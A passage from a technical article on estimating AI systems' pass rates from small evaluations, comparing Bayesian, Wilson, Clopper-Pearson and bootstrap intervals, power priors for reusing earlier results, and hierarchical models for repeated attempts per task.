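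Their other example is harder to dismiss. The newborn daughter of one of the three authors tested positive for a metabolic disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000. Hers was the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-positive rate is at its rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000, the chance that she has the disorder is 1.8%. With a Beta(1, 999) prior, based on expert advice, the posterior mean false-positive rate is 1/14,000 and the chance is 5.3%. The "conservative" bound made the danger to the child look smaller. An upper bound is cautious only if a high value is the bad outcome, so further calculations should use the whole posterior, or its mean if the formula requires only the mean.

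### Starting from an earlier version's results

An evaluator testing a new version of an AI system often has results for the old one, which can inform the prior. *Don't Pass@k* suggests similarly using a base model's results for its fine-tuned version, and a full-precision model's results for a compressed copy.

Suppose the old version passed 40 of 50 tests and the evaluator uses Beta(40, 10) as the prior. With 20 new tests, the prior has a weight of 50/70, or 71%. If the new version passes 17, the posterior is Beta(57, 13), with a mean of 0.814 and an interval of 0.716 to 0.896. That interval is about 40% narrower than the one from a uniform prior, which is useful when tests are expensive.

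If the new version is worse and passes only 10 of 20, the posterior is Beta(50, 20), with a mean of 0.714 and an interval of 0.604 to 0.813. A uniform prior would have given an interval of 0.298 to 0.702. The borrowed prior puts the estimate above the range that the new results support by themselves, and the narrow interval makes that estimate look reliable. If the true rate is now 0.5, it lies ten percentage points below the interval.

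The evaluator can at least notice the conflict. Under Beta(40, 10), the Beta-Binomial forecast gives a 1% chance of 10 or fewer passes in 20, so such a result is a good reason to doubt the prior. This check is much weaker for smaller changes, which are more common.

The simulations in *Don't Pass@k* show both effects. They use eight artificial models with 30 questions each, alter every model slightly, and then rank the altered versions using the originals' results along with new ones. A few old attempts per question improved the ranking when there were few new attempts. With 16 old attempts per question, the old results helped at first but made the ranking worse as new results came in.

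### Discounting old results

A power prior is a compromise between ignoring the old results and counting them in full. It raises the likelihood of the old results to a power α between 0 and 1. If the old version passed k₀ of n₀ tests, the old likelihood becomes θ^(αk₀) × (1 − θ)^(α(n₀ − k₀)). With an initial prior of Beta(a, b), the power prior is

Beta(a + αk₀, b + α(n₀ − k₀))

It is still a Beta distribution, so the usual update applies. At α = 0.2, the 50 old tests count as ten, with eight passes and two failures. Starting from Haldane's a = b = 0 gives these results:

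| Old results | Interval after 17 of 20 | Interval after 10 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored (uniform prior) | 0.637 to 0.946 | 0.298 to 0.702 |
| Counted at 20% | 0.683 to 0.942 | 0.423 to 0.765 |
| Counted in full | 0.716 to 0.896 | 0.604 to 0.813 |

The discounted prior gives up some precision when the versions agree, and in exchange its interval still contains 0.5 when they don't.

For 26 years, the power prior had no formula for choosing α. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives one, taking the best α to be the one that gives the best probability forecasts of the new results. For a single pass rate it is

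α = 1/(1 + 2n₀D), where D = θ₀ ln(θ₀/θ) + (1 − θ₀) ln((1 − θ₀)/(1 − θ))

Here θ₀ and θ are the true old and new pass rates, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when they are equal. The number of old tests that count is αn₀, and it can never exceed 1/(2D), however many there are. For an old pass rate of 80%, the formula gives:

| New pass rate | Most old tests worth counting | Tests to count out of 50 |
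|---|---|---|
| 80% | no limit | 50 |
| 85% | 55 | 26 |
| 70% | 19 | 14 |
| 50% | 3 | 2 or 3 |

If the pass rate improves by only five percentage points, 50 old tests count as half as many. The formula is an approximation, but Reznik checks it against exact calculations for pass/fail data. When the rate rises from 30% to 50%, the best α for 50 old tests is 0.097 by exact calculation and 0.108 by the formula, so they count as about five tests. Even 1,000 old tests count as only five or six.

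D is hard to know in advance because it depends on the new pass rate, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. Reznik argues that a rough guess at D is enough because forecasts are not very sensitive to α, and that the guess can come from the spread among several earlier studies. An evaluator who has seen pass rates move by about ten points between versions could decide in advance to count 10 or 15 of the 50 old tests.

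Letting the data choose α instead, by giving α its own prior and updating it along with θ, works badly because two datasets provide only one comparison from which to learn how much datasets differ. More patients in each trial do not help. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) shows that with a uniform prior on α, even perfect agreement between two enormous datasets moves the distribution of α only to about Beta(3/2, 1), raising its mean from 0.5 to 0.6. In the paper's example, two drug trials had success rates of 70.9% and 71.5%, and the distribution of α hardly moved. Pawel and colleagues suggest fixing α from outside knowledge, among other remedies.

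*Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) proves a related result for a wide class of models: α goes to zero if the datasets differ at all, but does not settle at one when they agree. Reznik regards only the failure to settle at one as a defect, since the best α should go to zero as n₀ grows, because a fixed number of old tests becomes an ever smaller fraction of the total.

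### Flat or informed?

Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors throughout, so that the benchmark results alone determine the error bars. They accept that an informative prior can give tighter intervals, but the best intervals require knowing the true distribution of pass rates, and that knowledge is usually missing or unreliable. They also worry that choosing an informative prior can be arbitrary and introduce bias.

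A uniform prior, which treats every pass rate as equally likely, can also be wrong. Bowyer and colleagues tested the effect by drawing true pass rates from three other distributions and analysing the simulated results with a uniform prior. They used Beta(10, 10), which is centred on 50%, Beta(100, 20), centred on 83%, and Beta(20, 100), centred on 17%. For each distribution, they drew 100 pass rates and simulated 200 datasets per rate, at sizes from 3 to 100 tests. The Bayesian intervals were too wide, so they contained the true rate more often than they should have. This error shrank fairly quickly as the number of tests grew.

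An interval that is too wide is a safer mistake than one that is too narrow, but it still loses precision. If pass rates follow Beta(100, 20) and a system passes 8 of 10 tests, an analyst who knows this distribution gets an interval of 0.762 to 0.890. The uniform prior gives 0.482 to 0.940, which is more than three times as wide. The tests of these priors also show only the loss of precision from assuming too little. They don't measure the error from assuming too much, as the evaluator above did by trusting the old version's 40 passes in 50.

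There is some evidence from real AI data that borrowing helps. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) estimates how well language models perform as judges, using only 10 samples from the dataset of interest and a prior built from similar public datasets. Borrowing cut the average error margin by 5% to 25%. This gain is useful, but it is far smaller than the best case in the simulated example, and it depends on choosing suitable datasets.

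Drug regulators have faced the same problem and have not banned informative priors. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) interprets the US Food and Drug Administration's January 2026 draft guidance as asking companies to justify their priors, especially when they borrow outside data, and to examine in advance how their trial design would perform. AI evaluators could do the same by fixing α before they run the new version and simulating what happens if the pass rate has dropped by 10 or 20 percentage points. They can also publish the raw counts, so readers who distrust the prior can replace it in one line of code.

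## How often do the intervals contain the true pass rate, and how wide are they?

A good 95% interval contains the true pass rate θ about 95% of the time and is as narrow as that allows. An interval's coverage is the share of simulated evaluations, run with a known θ, in which the interval contains θ.

The published simulations compare the Beta interval and the normal approximation with three other intervals.

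### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and bootstrap intervals

Where the normal approximation calculates its standard error from the observed rate, the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, tries every possible θ with that θ's own standard error, √(θ(1 − θ)/n). It keeps each θ that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed rate θ̂. The limits are therefore the two solutions of

(θ̂ − θ)² = z² × θ(1 − θ)/n, with z = 1.96

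This is a quadratic equation in θ, and for k passes in n tests its solutions are

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √( nθ̂(1 − θ̂) + z²/4 )

For k passes in n tests, the midpoint of the Wilson interval is (k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), which is also the posterior mean under a Beta(1.92, 1.92) prior. The interval's derivation involves no prior, but its midpoint equals the pass rate after adding nearly two passes and two failures to the data. If all n tests pass, the upper limit is exactly 1 and the lower limit is n/(n + 3.84), or 0.839 for 20 tests.

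The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit L is the pass rate at which k or more passes would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper limit U is the pass rate at which k or fewer passes would have that probability.

These limits are quantiles of Beta distributions. We can simulate a system with pass rate L by drawing n random numbers between 0 and 1 and counting a test as passed if its number is below L. The system gets k or more passes exactly when the kth smallest number is below L, and the kth smallest of n such numbers follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. L is therefore the point with 2.5% of that distribution below it. By the same reasoning, U is the point with 2.5% of Beta(k + 1, n − k) above it.

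*Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) gives the Clopper-Pearson limits a Bayesian reading, with a different prior for each. The lower limit comes from a Beta(0, 1) prior, which adds one failure and no passes, and the upper limit comes from Beta(1, 0), which adds one pass and no failures. For 17 passes in 20, a uniform prior gives Beta(18, 4) for both limits, while Clopper-Pearson uses Beta(17, 4) for the lower and Beta(18, 3) for the upper. Each change moves a limit outwards, so the interval is wider than the uniform-prior credible interval. Clopper-Pearson removes only one of the uniform prior's two pseudo-counts at each limit, so Bowyer and colleagues are only half right to describe it as the credible interval with the uniform prior removed. Removing both at each limit would give the Haldane interval, which is narrower.

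The bootstrap computes an interval by resampling the observed results instead of using a formula for the standard error. A program draws n results at random, with replacement, from the n observed results and records their pass rate. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of those rates. If the system passed every test, every resample contains only passes, so the interval has zero width, as it does with the normal approximation.

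| 95% interval | 17 passes in 20 | 20 passes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.694 to 1.006 | 1.000 to 1.000 |
| Bootstrap | 0.700 to 1.000 | 1.000 to 1.000 |
| Wilson | 0.640 to 0.948 | 0.839 to 1.000 |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.637 to 0.946 | 0.839 to 0.999 |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 0.651 to 0.956 | 0.883 to 1.000 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.621 to 0.968 | 0.832 to 1.000 |

The Wilson interval and the uniform-prior interval are almost the same. SciPy computes both of the older intervals:

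```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

result = binomtest(17, 20)
result.proportion_ci(method="wilson")  # 0.640 to 0.948
result.proportion_ci(method="exact")   # Clopper-Pearson: 0.621 to 0.968
```

### When the true rate comes from the prior

In their main single-model experiment, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true pass rates from a uniform distribution. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tests), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They computed intervals for every dataset at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

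The normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals contained the true pass rate too rarely. Even with 100 tests, the 95% normal-approximation intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and Beta intervals with a uniform prior had coverage close to the stated level at every sample size. The normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals were also wider than they needed to be for their coverage.

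The Beta interval was almost certain to pass this coverage check because the simulation drew θ from the same uniform prior that the analysis assumes. For example, across the simulated datasets in which the system passed 8 of 10 tests, the true rates follow the posterior, Beta(9, 3), and 95% of them lie between 0.482 and 0.940. The same is true for every other count, so the overall coverage must be 95%, apart from random error in the simulation. The result confirms that the code is correct, but it doesn't show how the interval performs for a system with a specific pass rate, such as 0.95.

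Drawing the true pass rates uniformly also affects the normal approximation's coverage, because it makes every count of passes from 0 to n equally likely. When a system passes all or none of its tests, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, which always misses the true rate. These are 2 of the n + 1 possible counts, so they make up half of all datasets with 3 tests and about 2% with 100 tests. Leaving them out raises the coverage at 100 tests from 92.5% to about 94.4%, so they account for most of the shortfall at that size. The problem would be rare for systems with pass rates near 50%, but much more common for nearly perfect systems than the experiment suggests.

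The Wilson result is more informative than the Beta result because Wilson's formula doesn't guarantee the right average coverage. But the Wilson result is still an average over all pass rates.

### When the true rate is fixed

Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations with θ fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, using 3,000 datasets for each value. They report similar results to their tests of mismatched priors, where the Beta intervals were too wide in small samples but soon improved as the samples grew.

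For a fixed θ there is no need to simulate, because the coverage can only come from a short list of counts. Find every count whose interval contains θ and add up the binomial probabilities of those counts. With 20 tests the results are:

| True pass rate | Normal approximation | Wilson | Beta, uniform prior | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| 0.80 | 92.1% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 97.8% |
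| 0.90 | 87.6% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| 0.95 | 63.9% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 98.4% |

At a pass rate of 0.95, the normal approximation misses more than a third of the time, nearly always when the system gets a perfect score. The Beta interval misses far less often, but its coverage is slightly below 95%, so it isn't always cautious. It misses whenever the system passes 17 or fewer, because the interval for 17 passes ends at 0.946. The Wilson interval for 17 passes ends at 0.948, so it misses too.

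Near-misses like this make coverage jump as θ or n changes, because whenever an interval's limit crosses θ, the whole probability of that count drops out of the sum or comes back in. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed how severe this is for the normal approximation. At a true rate of 0.5, coverage is 95.1% with 17 tests but 90.4% with 18. The interval for five passes reaches 0.511 with 17 tests, so it contains 0.5, but only 0.485 with 18. More tests don't reliably improve coverage. At a true rate of 0.2 (or 0.8, by symmetry), it is 94.6% with 30 tests and 92.8% with 98.

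Their most extreme example has a failure rate of 0.5%, which is realistic for a system close to deployment. Coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 tests and then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because the interval for one failure in 592 tests stops just below 0.5% and so misses the true rate. A system with this failure rate has exactly one failure in 592 tests about 15% of the time.

Coverage oscillates to some extent for all non-random intervals, including Wilson's. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) simulated sample sizes from 10 to 250 and true rates from 0.5 to 0.95. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage was 0.89, with 11 tests and a true rate of 0.95. If 9 of the 11 tests pass, the interval's upper limit is 0.949, just below the true rate. If 10 of 12 pass, the upper limit is 0.953, just above it. Exact coverage is 90% with 11 tests and 98% with 12, so the worst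 case deserves little weight.

### A guarantee or an average?

Clopper-Pearson is the only interval in the table with at least 95% coverage at every true pass rate θ. It is called "exact" because it uses the exact binomial distribution, but its coverage is usually higher than 95%, often by several points. Thulin (2012), in *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, notes that exact coverage is impossible because the number of passes is a whole number. An evaluator therefore has to choose between coverage of at least 95% for every θ and coverage of about 95% on average.

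Thulin favours average coverage and adjusts the Clopper-Pearson interval accordingly, using a prior to weight the pass rates by importance. That seems reasonable for a leaderboard or a research paper, where slightly low coverage at some values of θ balances slightly high coverage at others. It is less suitable for a single high-stakes decision about one system, because the system has only one pass rate, and if coverage is low at that rate, a good average doesn't help. A regulator who wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on a prior could reasonably ask for the unadjusted Clopper-Pearson interval and accept the extra width.

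An average over pass rates also depends on how they are weighted. A uniform prior gives pass rates between 0.9 and 1 the same weight as those between 0.4 and 0.5. If most of the systems under test have pass rates between 0.9 and 1, the evaluator needs the average over that range.

### Simulations built to resemble AI evaluations

Arawjo tested these methods while choosing the defaults for evalstats, a Python package for analysing small AI evaluations. The simulations used 12 fixed pass rates from 0.02 to 0.98, with 2,000 datasets for each combination of pass rate and sample size. Since the rates were fixed, the Bayesian intervals had no built-in advantage. More than half of the rates were at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, which made the test hard.

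| 95% interval | Coverage with 15 tests | Coverage at all sizes | Worst single case | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.182 |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 82.5% | 16.6% | 0.183 |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.209 |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 96.3% | 95.6% | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| Other Bayesian interval | 96.7% | 94.9% | 81.0% | 0.209 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.230 |

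With 100 tests, the bootstrap and normal-approximation intervals still contained the true pass rate only 91% of the time, while Wilson intervals contained it about 95% of the time throughout. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 tests. The bootstrap can only resample the results it has, so if all 15 tests pass, there are no failures to resample. It has this limitation even though it doesn't assume a bell curve and has a reputation as the safe choice when a formula's assumptions are in doubt.

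The Bayesian interval with the 81% worst case behaves as a uniform-prior Beta interval would. A system with a true pass rate of 0.98 passes all of 10 tests 82% of the time, and the resulting interval contains 0.98. If it fails once, the interval runs from 0.587 to 0.977 and narrowly misses, so the exact coverage is 82%. The Jeffreys prior does better here because it pulls the estimate less strongly towards 0.5. The uniform prior's error is cautious for a claim of reliability, since the interval lies entirely below the true pass rate, but the same pull towards 0.5 would be incautious for a claim that some bad behaviour is common.

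Arawjo also scored each method on width and accuracy together, using the interval score. This is the interval's width, plus 40 times the distance to the true pass rate if the interval misses it, so lower is better. Jeffreys scored 0.239, Wilson 0.244 and Clopper-Pearson 0.248, against 0.441 for the normal approximation. The package uses Wilson instead of Jeffreys because Arawjo prefers a frequentist method for consistency. The difference between the Wilson and Jeffreys scores is too small to matter to most evaluators.

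The normal approximation did better on real data than on synthetic data, probably because fewer of the real pass rates were extreme. Arawjo took results from large benchmarks, treated the score on each full benchmark as the true rate, and repeatedly drew small samples. With 15 tests, the normal intervals contained the true rate 84.9% of the time and the bootstrap intervals 85.5%, and both were close to 95% by 100 tests. Wilson intervals contained it about 96% of the time at every sample size. The real-data figures are probably a better guide to a typical evaluation today, and the synthetic figures are probably better for a system that almost always passes.

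Anglin found similarly poor coverage at a true pass rate of 0.95. With 10 tests, the normal approximation's intervals contained the true rate 40% of the time, and the bootstrap's 38%. Adding one artificial pass and one artificial failure to the data before resampling raised the bootstrap's coverage to about 95% or more. A uniform prior adds the same two pseudo-counts. The modified bootstrap is mainly useful for scores that are not simple pass rates, and the Beta formula is easier for a pass rate.

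Very small samples still reveal little about the true pass rate. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents that operate phone apps, using Wilson intervals for repeated runs of the same task setup. It states that coverage is close to the intended level even with three runs. That is generous, because the exact coverage with three runs ranges from 83% to 100% depending on the true rate. More importantly, three passes in three runs give a 95% interval from 0.44 to 1, which correctly reflects how little three runs reveal but is too wide for choosing between two agents. Arawjo's package does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 tests.

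### What each number of tests can resolve

The next table shows how the uniform-prior interval narrows when the observed pass rate stays at 80%:

| Tests | Passes | Posterior standard deviation | 95% credible interval | Width in points | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.120 | 0.48 to 0.94 | 46 | 0.55 to 1.05 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.087 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 34 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.056 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 22 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
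| 100 | 80 | 0.040 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 16 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| 200 | 160 | 0.028 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 11 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| 300 | 240 | 0.023 | 0.75 to 0.84 | 9 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

If a system passes 8 of 10 tests, we can barely tell whether it works half the time or 94% of the time. If it keeps passing 80% of its tests, a buyer who needs a 90% pass rate can rule it out after 50 tests but not after 20. Ruling out a pass rate of 85% takes about 200 tests.

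Comparing two systems is harder because both estimates are uncertain. If each system has a separate set of tests and both score around 80%, the standard deviation of the difference is √2 times the one in the table. With 20 tests per system, the gap has to be about 24 percentage points before the 95% range for the difference excludes zero. With 100 tests it has to be about 11 points, and with 300 about 6. Many of the gaps people discuss on leaderboards are smaller than that. Running both systems on the same tasks can reduce the required gap.

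An evaluator can also work backwards from the precision needed. Anglin gives sample sizes for the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two passes and two failures to the counts and then applies the normal-approximation formula:

| True pass rate | Tests for ±10 points | Tests for ±5 points | Tests for ±2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 0.95 | 31 | 93 | 314 |

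Fewer tests are needed to reach a given interval width when the pass rate is high, because the results vary less. That number may still be too few, since a high pass rate usually has to be estimated more precisely. An error of 2.5 points is small for a system that passes 80% of the time, but it is half the failure rate of a system that passes 95% of the time.

The choice of interval doesn't change the width much. In Arawjo's simulations, Clopper-Pearson intervals were about 10% wider on average than Wilson intervals, whereas halving the width takes about four times as many tests.

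### When is the normal approximation good enough?

For an observed rate of 80%, the error in the table seems tolerable at around 100 tests, where both ends of the interval are about one percentage point too high. With 200 tests, the error is about half a point, much less than the interval's width.

The normal approximation needs more tests to approach its stated coverage when the pass rate is higher. At a true rate of 0.95, its exact coverage is 64% with 20 tests, 88% with 100 and 93% with 300. At 0.995, coverage can still be only 79% with nearly 600 tests, as the earlier example showed. The shortfall also depends on the confidence level. Brown and colleagues found that the 99% interval has an average coverage of only 88.3% with 20 tests, and that its coverage stays below 99% at every true rate for any sample of up to 45 tests.

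So a cutoff based on the number of tests alone won't work. The number of failures, or of passes if those are rarer, is a better guide. Many textbooks therefore allow the normal approximation if the expected numbers of passes and failures are both at least 5, or in stricter versions at least 10. Brown and colleagues show that even the stricter rule is too lax. With 40 tests and a true rate of 0.5, the expected numbers are 20 and 20, yet coverage is 91.9%. They also prove that as the number of tests grows, the worst-case coverage tends to at most 87.5% if the rule requires 5 expected failures, and to at most 92.6% if it requires 10.

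The error is usually unimportant once there are a few hundred tests, with several dozen passes and several dozen failures. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for 40 tests or fewer. Above 40, they find little difference between those two and Agresti-Coull, and they recommend Agresti-Coull because its formula is the simplest. Software can compute any of these intervals in one line, and they remain valid in large samples, so an evaluator can use Wilson or a Beta interval at every sample size.

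## What changes when there are several attempts at each task?

The Wilson and Beta intervals assume that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task usually aren't. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how quickly AI agents operate a computer, ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 desktop tasks. In the standard setup, the model passed 42 tasks all five times, passed two tasks four times, and failed the other six every time. That is 218 passes in 250 attempts, or 87%. If every attempt had an independent 87% chance of passing, the model would have passed about 25 tasks all five times and would almost never have failed a task five times in a row.

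Agreement is not always this strong. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range model five times on 32 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. An evaluator therefore can't assume that repeated attempts add almost no information, or that they add as much as new tasks.

### Ten tasks, ten attempts each

Suppose a system makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and passes

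10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 3, 1 and 0

of them, for a total of 67 passes in 100 attempts. Here are three ways to analyse this result.

Complete pooling ignores which task each attempt belongs to. With a uniform prior, 67 passes in 100 attempts give a Beta(68, 34) posterior, which has a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.046.

No pooling treats each task as a separate problem with its own uniform prior. A task with k passes gets the posterior Beta(1 + k, 11 − k), and the evaluator averages the ten pass rates. The posterior mean of this average is 77/120, or 0.642. Its variance is the sum of the ten posterior variances divided by 10², which gives a standard deviation of 0.032.

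The last analysis treats the tasks as the sample. Each task's observed pass rate is one observation, so there are ten: 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and so on. Their standard deviation is 0.389, so the standard error is 0.389/√10 = 0.123.

| Analysis | Estimate | Standard deviation or error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 0.667 | 0.046 | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Separate uniform priors, averaged | 0.642 | 0.032 | 0.58 to 0.70 |
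| Tasks as a sample | 0.670 | 0.123 | 0.43 to 0.91 |

The widest range is nearly four times as wide as the narrowest, and all three come from the same 100 results.

### These tasks, or tasks like them?

The last two rows are both reasonable, but they measure uncertainty about different averages. The 0.032 is for the average pass rate on these ten tasks, which corresponds to NIST's "benchmark accuracy". The 0.123 is for μ (mu), the average pass rate over all tasks of this kind, which corresponds to NIST's "generalized accuracy".

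If the system attempts the same ten tasks again, the total will probably be close to 67, because the system nearly always passes five of the tasks and nearly always fails two. Only the tasks in between add much chance variation. The total could change more with ten new tasks, because this set happened to include three tasks that the system usually fails, and another set might include one or five.

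Complete pooling doesn't answer either question, because it assumes that every attempt has the same 67% chance of passing. It overstates how much the results would vary in a rerun of these tasks, where most outcomes are nearly certain, and it ignores the variation that comes from choosing the tasks.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both errors on real results. They ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. For a typical model, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for the same problems. They also simulated 1,000 evaluations of the same size, with task pass rates resembling those of one of the models, and counted how often three intervals contained each target:

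| 95% interval | Contains average over the tested tasks | Contains average over all such tasks | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Wilson | 100.0% | 66.6% | 8.4 |
| For the tested tasks only | 93.6% | 34.7% | 4.1 |
| From the spread between tasks | 100.0% | 94.7% | 17.1 |

The middle row should worry anyone who publishes a score from many repeated runs. Its interval is nearly right for the tested tasks, but it misses the system's pass rate on other tasks about two times in three.

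The right target depends on how the evaluator will use the estimate. The narrow interval is appropriate for checking whether an update has broken anything on a fixed list of tasks, and the wide one for deciding whether to deploy the system on new work. Most readers of a benchmark score care about new work, so evaluators should report the wide interval by default and say so if they report the narrow one.

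Another fault of complete pooling is that it gives more weight to tasks with more attempts. Suppose five easy tasks with a pass rate of 95% get two attempts each, and five hard tasks with a pass rate of 20% get 18 each. The average pass rate is 57.5%, but the pooled rate will be about 27.5%. This can easily happen with the adaptive testing in *Knowing When to Stop*, which stops early on tasks with consistent results and makes more attempts at the rest.

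### A distribution of task pass rates

A hierarchical model can answer both questions. It has two levels:

θ_t ~ Beta(κμ, κ(1 − μ))

k_t ~ Binomial(n_t, θ_t)

The symbol ~ means "is drawn from". Each task t has its own pass rate θ_t, drawn from a Beta distribution that all the tasks share. The system makes n_t attempts at the task and passes k_t of them. The two Beta parameters add up to κ (kappa), and their ratio determines the mean μ. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses ν instead of κ, in a model where the groups are areas of use rather than tasks. It gives ν a Gamma prior, a common choice for a parameter that must be positive.

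The concentration κ measures how alike the tasks are. When κ is very large, all the tasks have nearly the same pass rate, as complete pooling assumes. When κ is near zero, the system either always passes a task or always fails it. Separate uniform priors are the special case with μ fixed at ½ and κ at 2, which makes both Beta parameters 1.

The variance of a Beta distribution gives the spread of the task pass rates directly:

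variance of θ_t = μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)

This is also the covariance between two attempts at the same task, since they have nothing in common except θ_t. A single attempt at a random task has variance μ(1 − μ). Dividing one by the other gives the correlation within a task:

ρ = 1/(κ + 1)

We can estimate κ for the ten-task example from the variance of the ten observed rates, which is 0.151. About 0.009 of that is chance variation from having only ten attempts per task, which leaves 0.142 for real differences between the tasks. Dividing μ(1 − μ), which is about 0.221, by 0.142 gives about 1.56 for κ + 1, so κ is about 0.56. κ also equals the average variance within a task, θ_t(1 − θ_t), divided by the variance between tasks, which gives a second estimate of 0.094/0.142, or about 0.67. Neither estimate is precise, because there are only ten tasks. The examples below use κ = 2/3, which is close to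 the observed pass rate of 67% only by coincidence.

With κ = 2/3, the correlation is 0.6. If the system passes its first attempt at a new task, its chance of passing the second rises from 67% to 87%. If it fails the first, that chance drops to 27%. The shared distribution is Beta(0.45, 0.22), a U-shaped curve with most of its probability near 0 and 1.

Two sets of tasks can have the same average but very different values of κ. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) splits the variation in benchmark results into variation between questions and variation within each question. NIST's summary of the paper compares two question sets on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent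 on each table question than on each logic question, but their results varied more from one table question to the next. The table questions therefore behave like a set with a lower κ, although the paper fits a different kind of model.

The following table shows what κ does when μ is 0.67 and the system makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks:

| κ | Standard deviation of task pass rates | Correlation within a task | Weight on the shared mean | Effective sample size |
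|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 6% | 16 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 9% | 18 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 17% | 25 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 47% | 53 |
| 99 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 91% | 92 |

The weight in the fourth column determines how much each task's estimate depends on results from the other tasks. The effective sample size measures how much the evaluator has learned about μ.

### How much is another attempt worth?

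The number of passes in m attempts at one task has a Beta-Binomial distribution, so its variance is 1 + (m − 1)/(κ + 1) times that of a binomial. If N is the total number of attempts, with m at each task, then for estimating μ they are worth only

N / (1 + (m − 1)/(κ + 1))

independent attempts. Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. In the ten-task example it is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so 100 attempts carry as much information about μ as 15.6 attempts at 15.6 different tasks. A standard error based on 15.6 attempts is about 0.12, in agreement with the earlier calculation.

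Adding attempts at the same ten tasks soon stops helping:

| Attempts at each of ten tasks | Effective sample size at κ = 2/3 | At κ = 1 | At κ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 13 | 18 |
| 5 | 14.7 | 17 | 36 |
| 10 | 15.6 | 18 | 53 |
| 100 | 16.6 | 20 | 92 |
| No limit | 16.7 | 20 | 100 |

The effective sample size can't exceed the number of tasks times κ + 1, however many attempts the system makes. Zhou and colleagues call their equivalent of κ + 1 the variance ceiling, because it is the largest factor by which repetition can reduce a score's variance. At κ = 2/3, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for μ by 23% compared with a single attempt per task, whereas one attempt at each of 100 tasks would narrow it by 68%.

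New tasks are often much more expensive than new attempts, though, because someone has to write and check them. Let c be the cost of a task and g the cost of an attempt. A fixed budget then buys a number of tasks proportional to 1/(c + mg), and the variance of the estimate of μ is proportional to (1 + κ/m) divided by the number of tasks. The best m therefore minimises (1 + κ/m)(c + mg), which gives

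m = √(κc/g)

If κ is 2/3, about eight attempts per task is best when a task costs as much as 100 attempts, and one is enough when a task costs no more than an attempt.

Making at least two attempts at each task also makes it possible to estimate κ. With only one, every task shows either one pass or none, and the probability of a pass is μ whatever κ is, so the results carry no information about κ. Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot with two or three runs to estimate the variation within and between tasks, then spending the rest of the budget on problems. That seems sensible for estimating μ, but every additional attempt is useful to an evaluator interested only in the tested tasks.

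### Many attempts at a fixed set of questions

*Don't Pass@k* (Mohsen Hariri and three co-authors, ICLR 2026) develops the fixed-task approach in detail. It proposes a method for ranking language models that attempt the same questions many times. The method is mainly an alternative to pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question passes.

The method gives each question its own prior. For pass/fail results this is a uniform Beta prior, and with n attempts at each of M questions the estimate and its variance are

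estimate = (1/M) × Σ (1 + k_t)/(n + 2)

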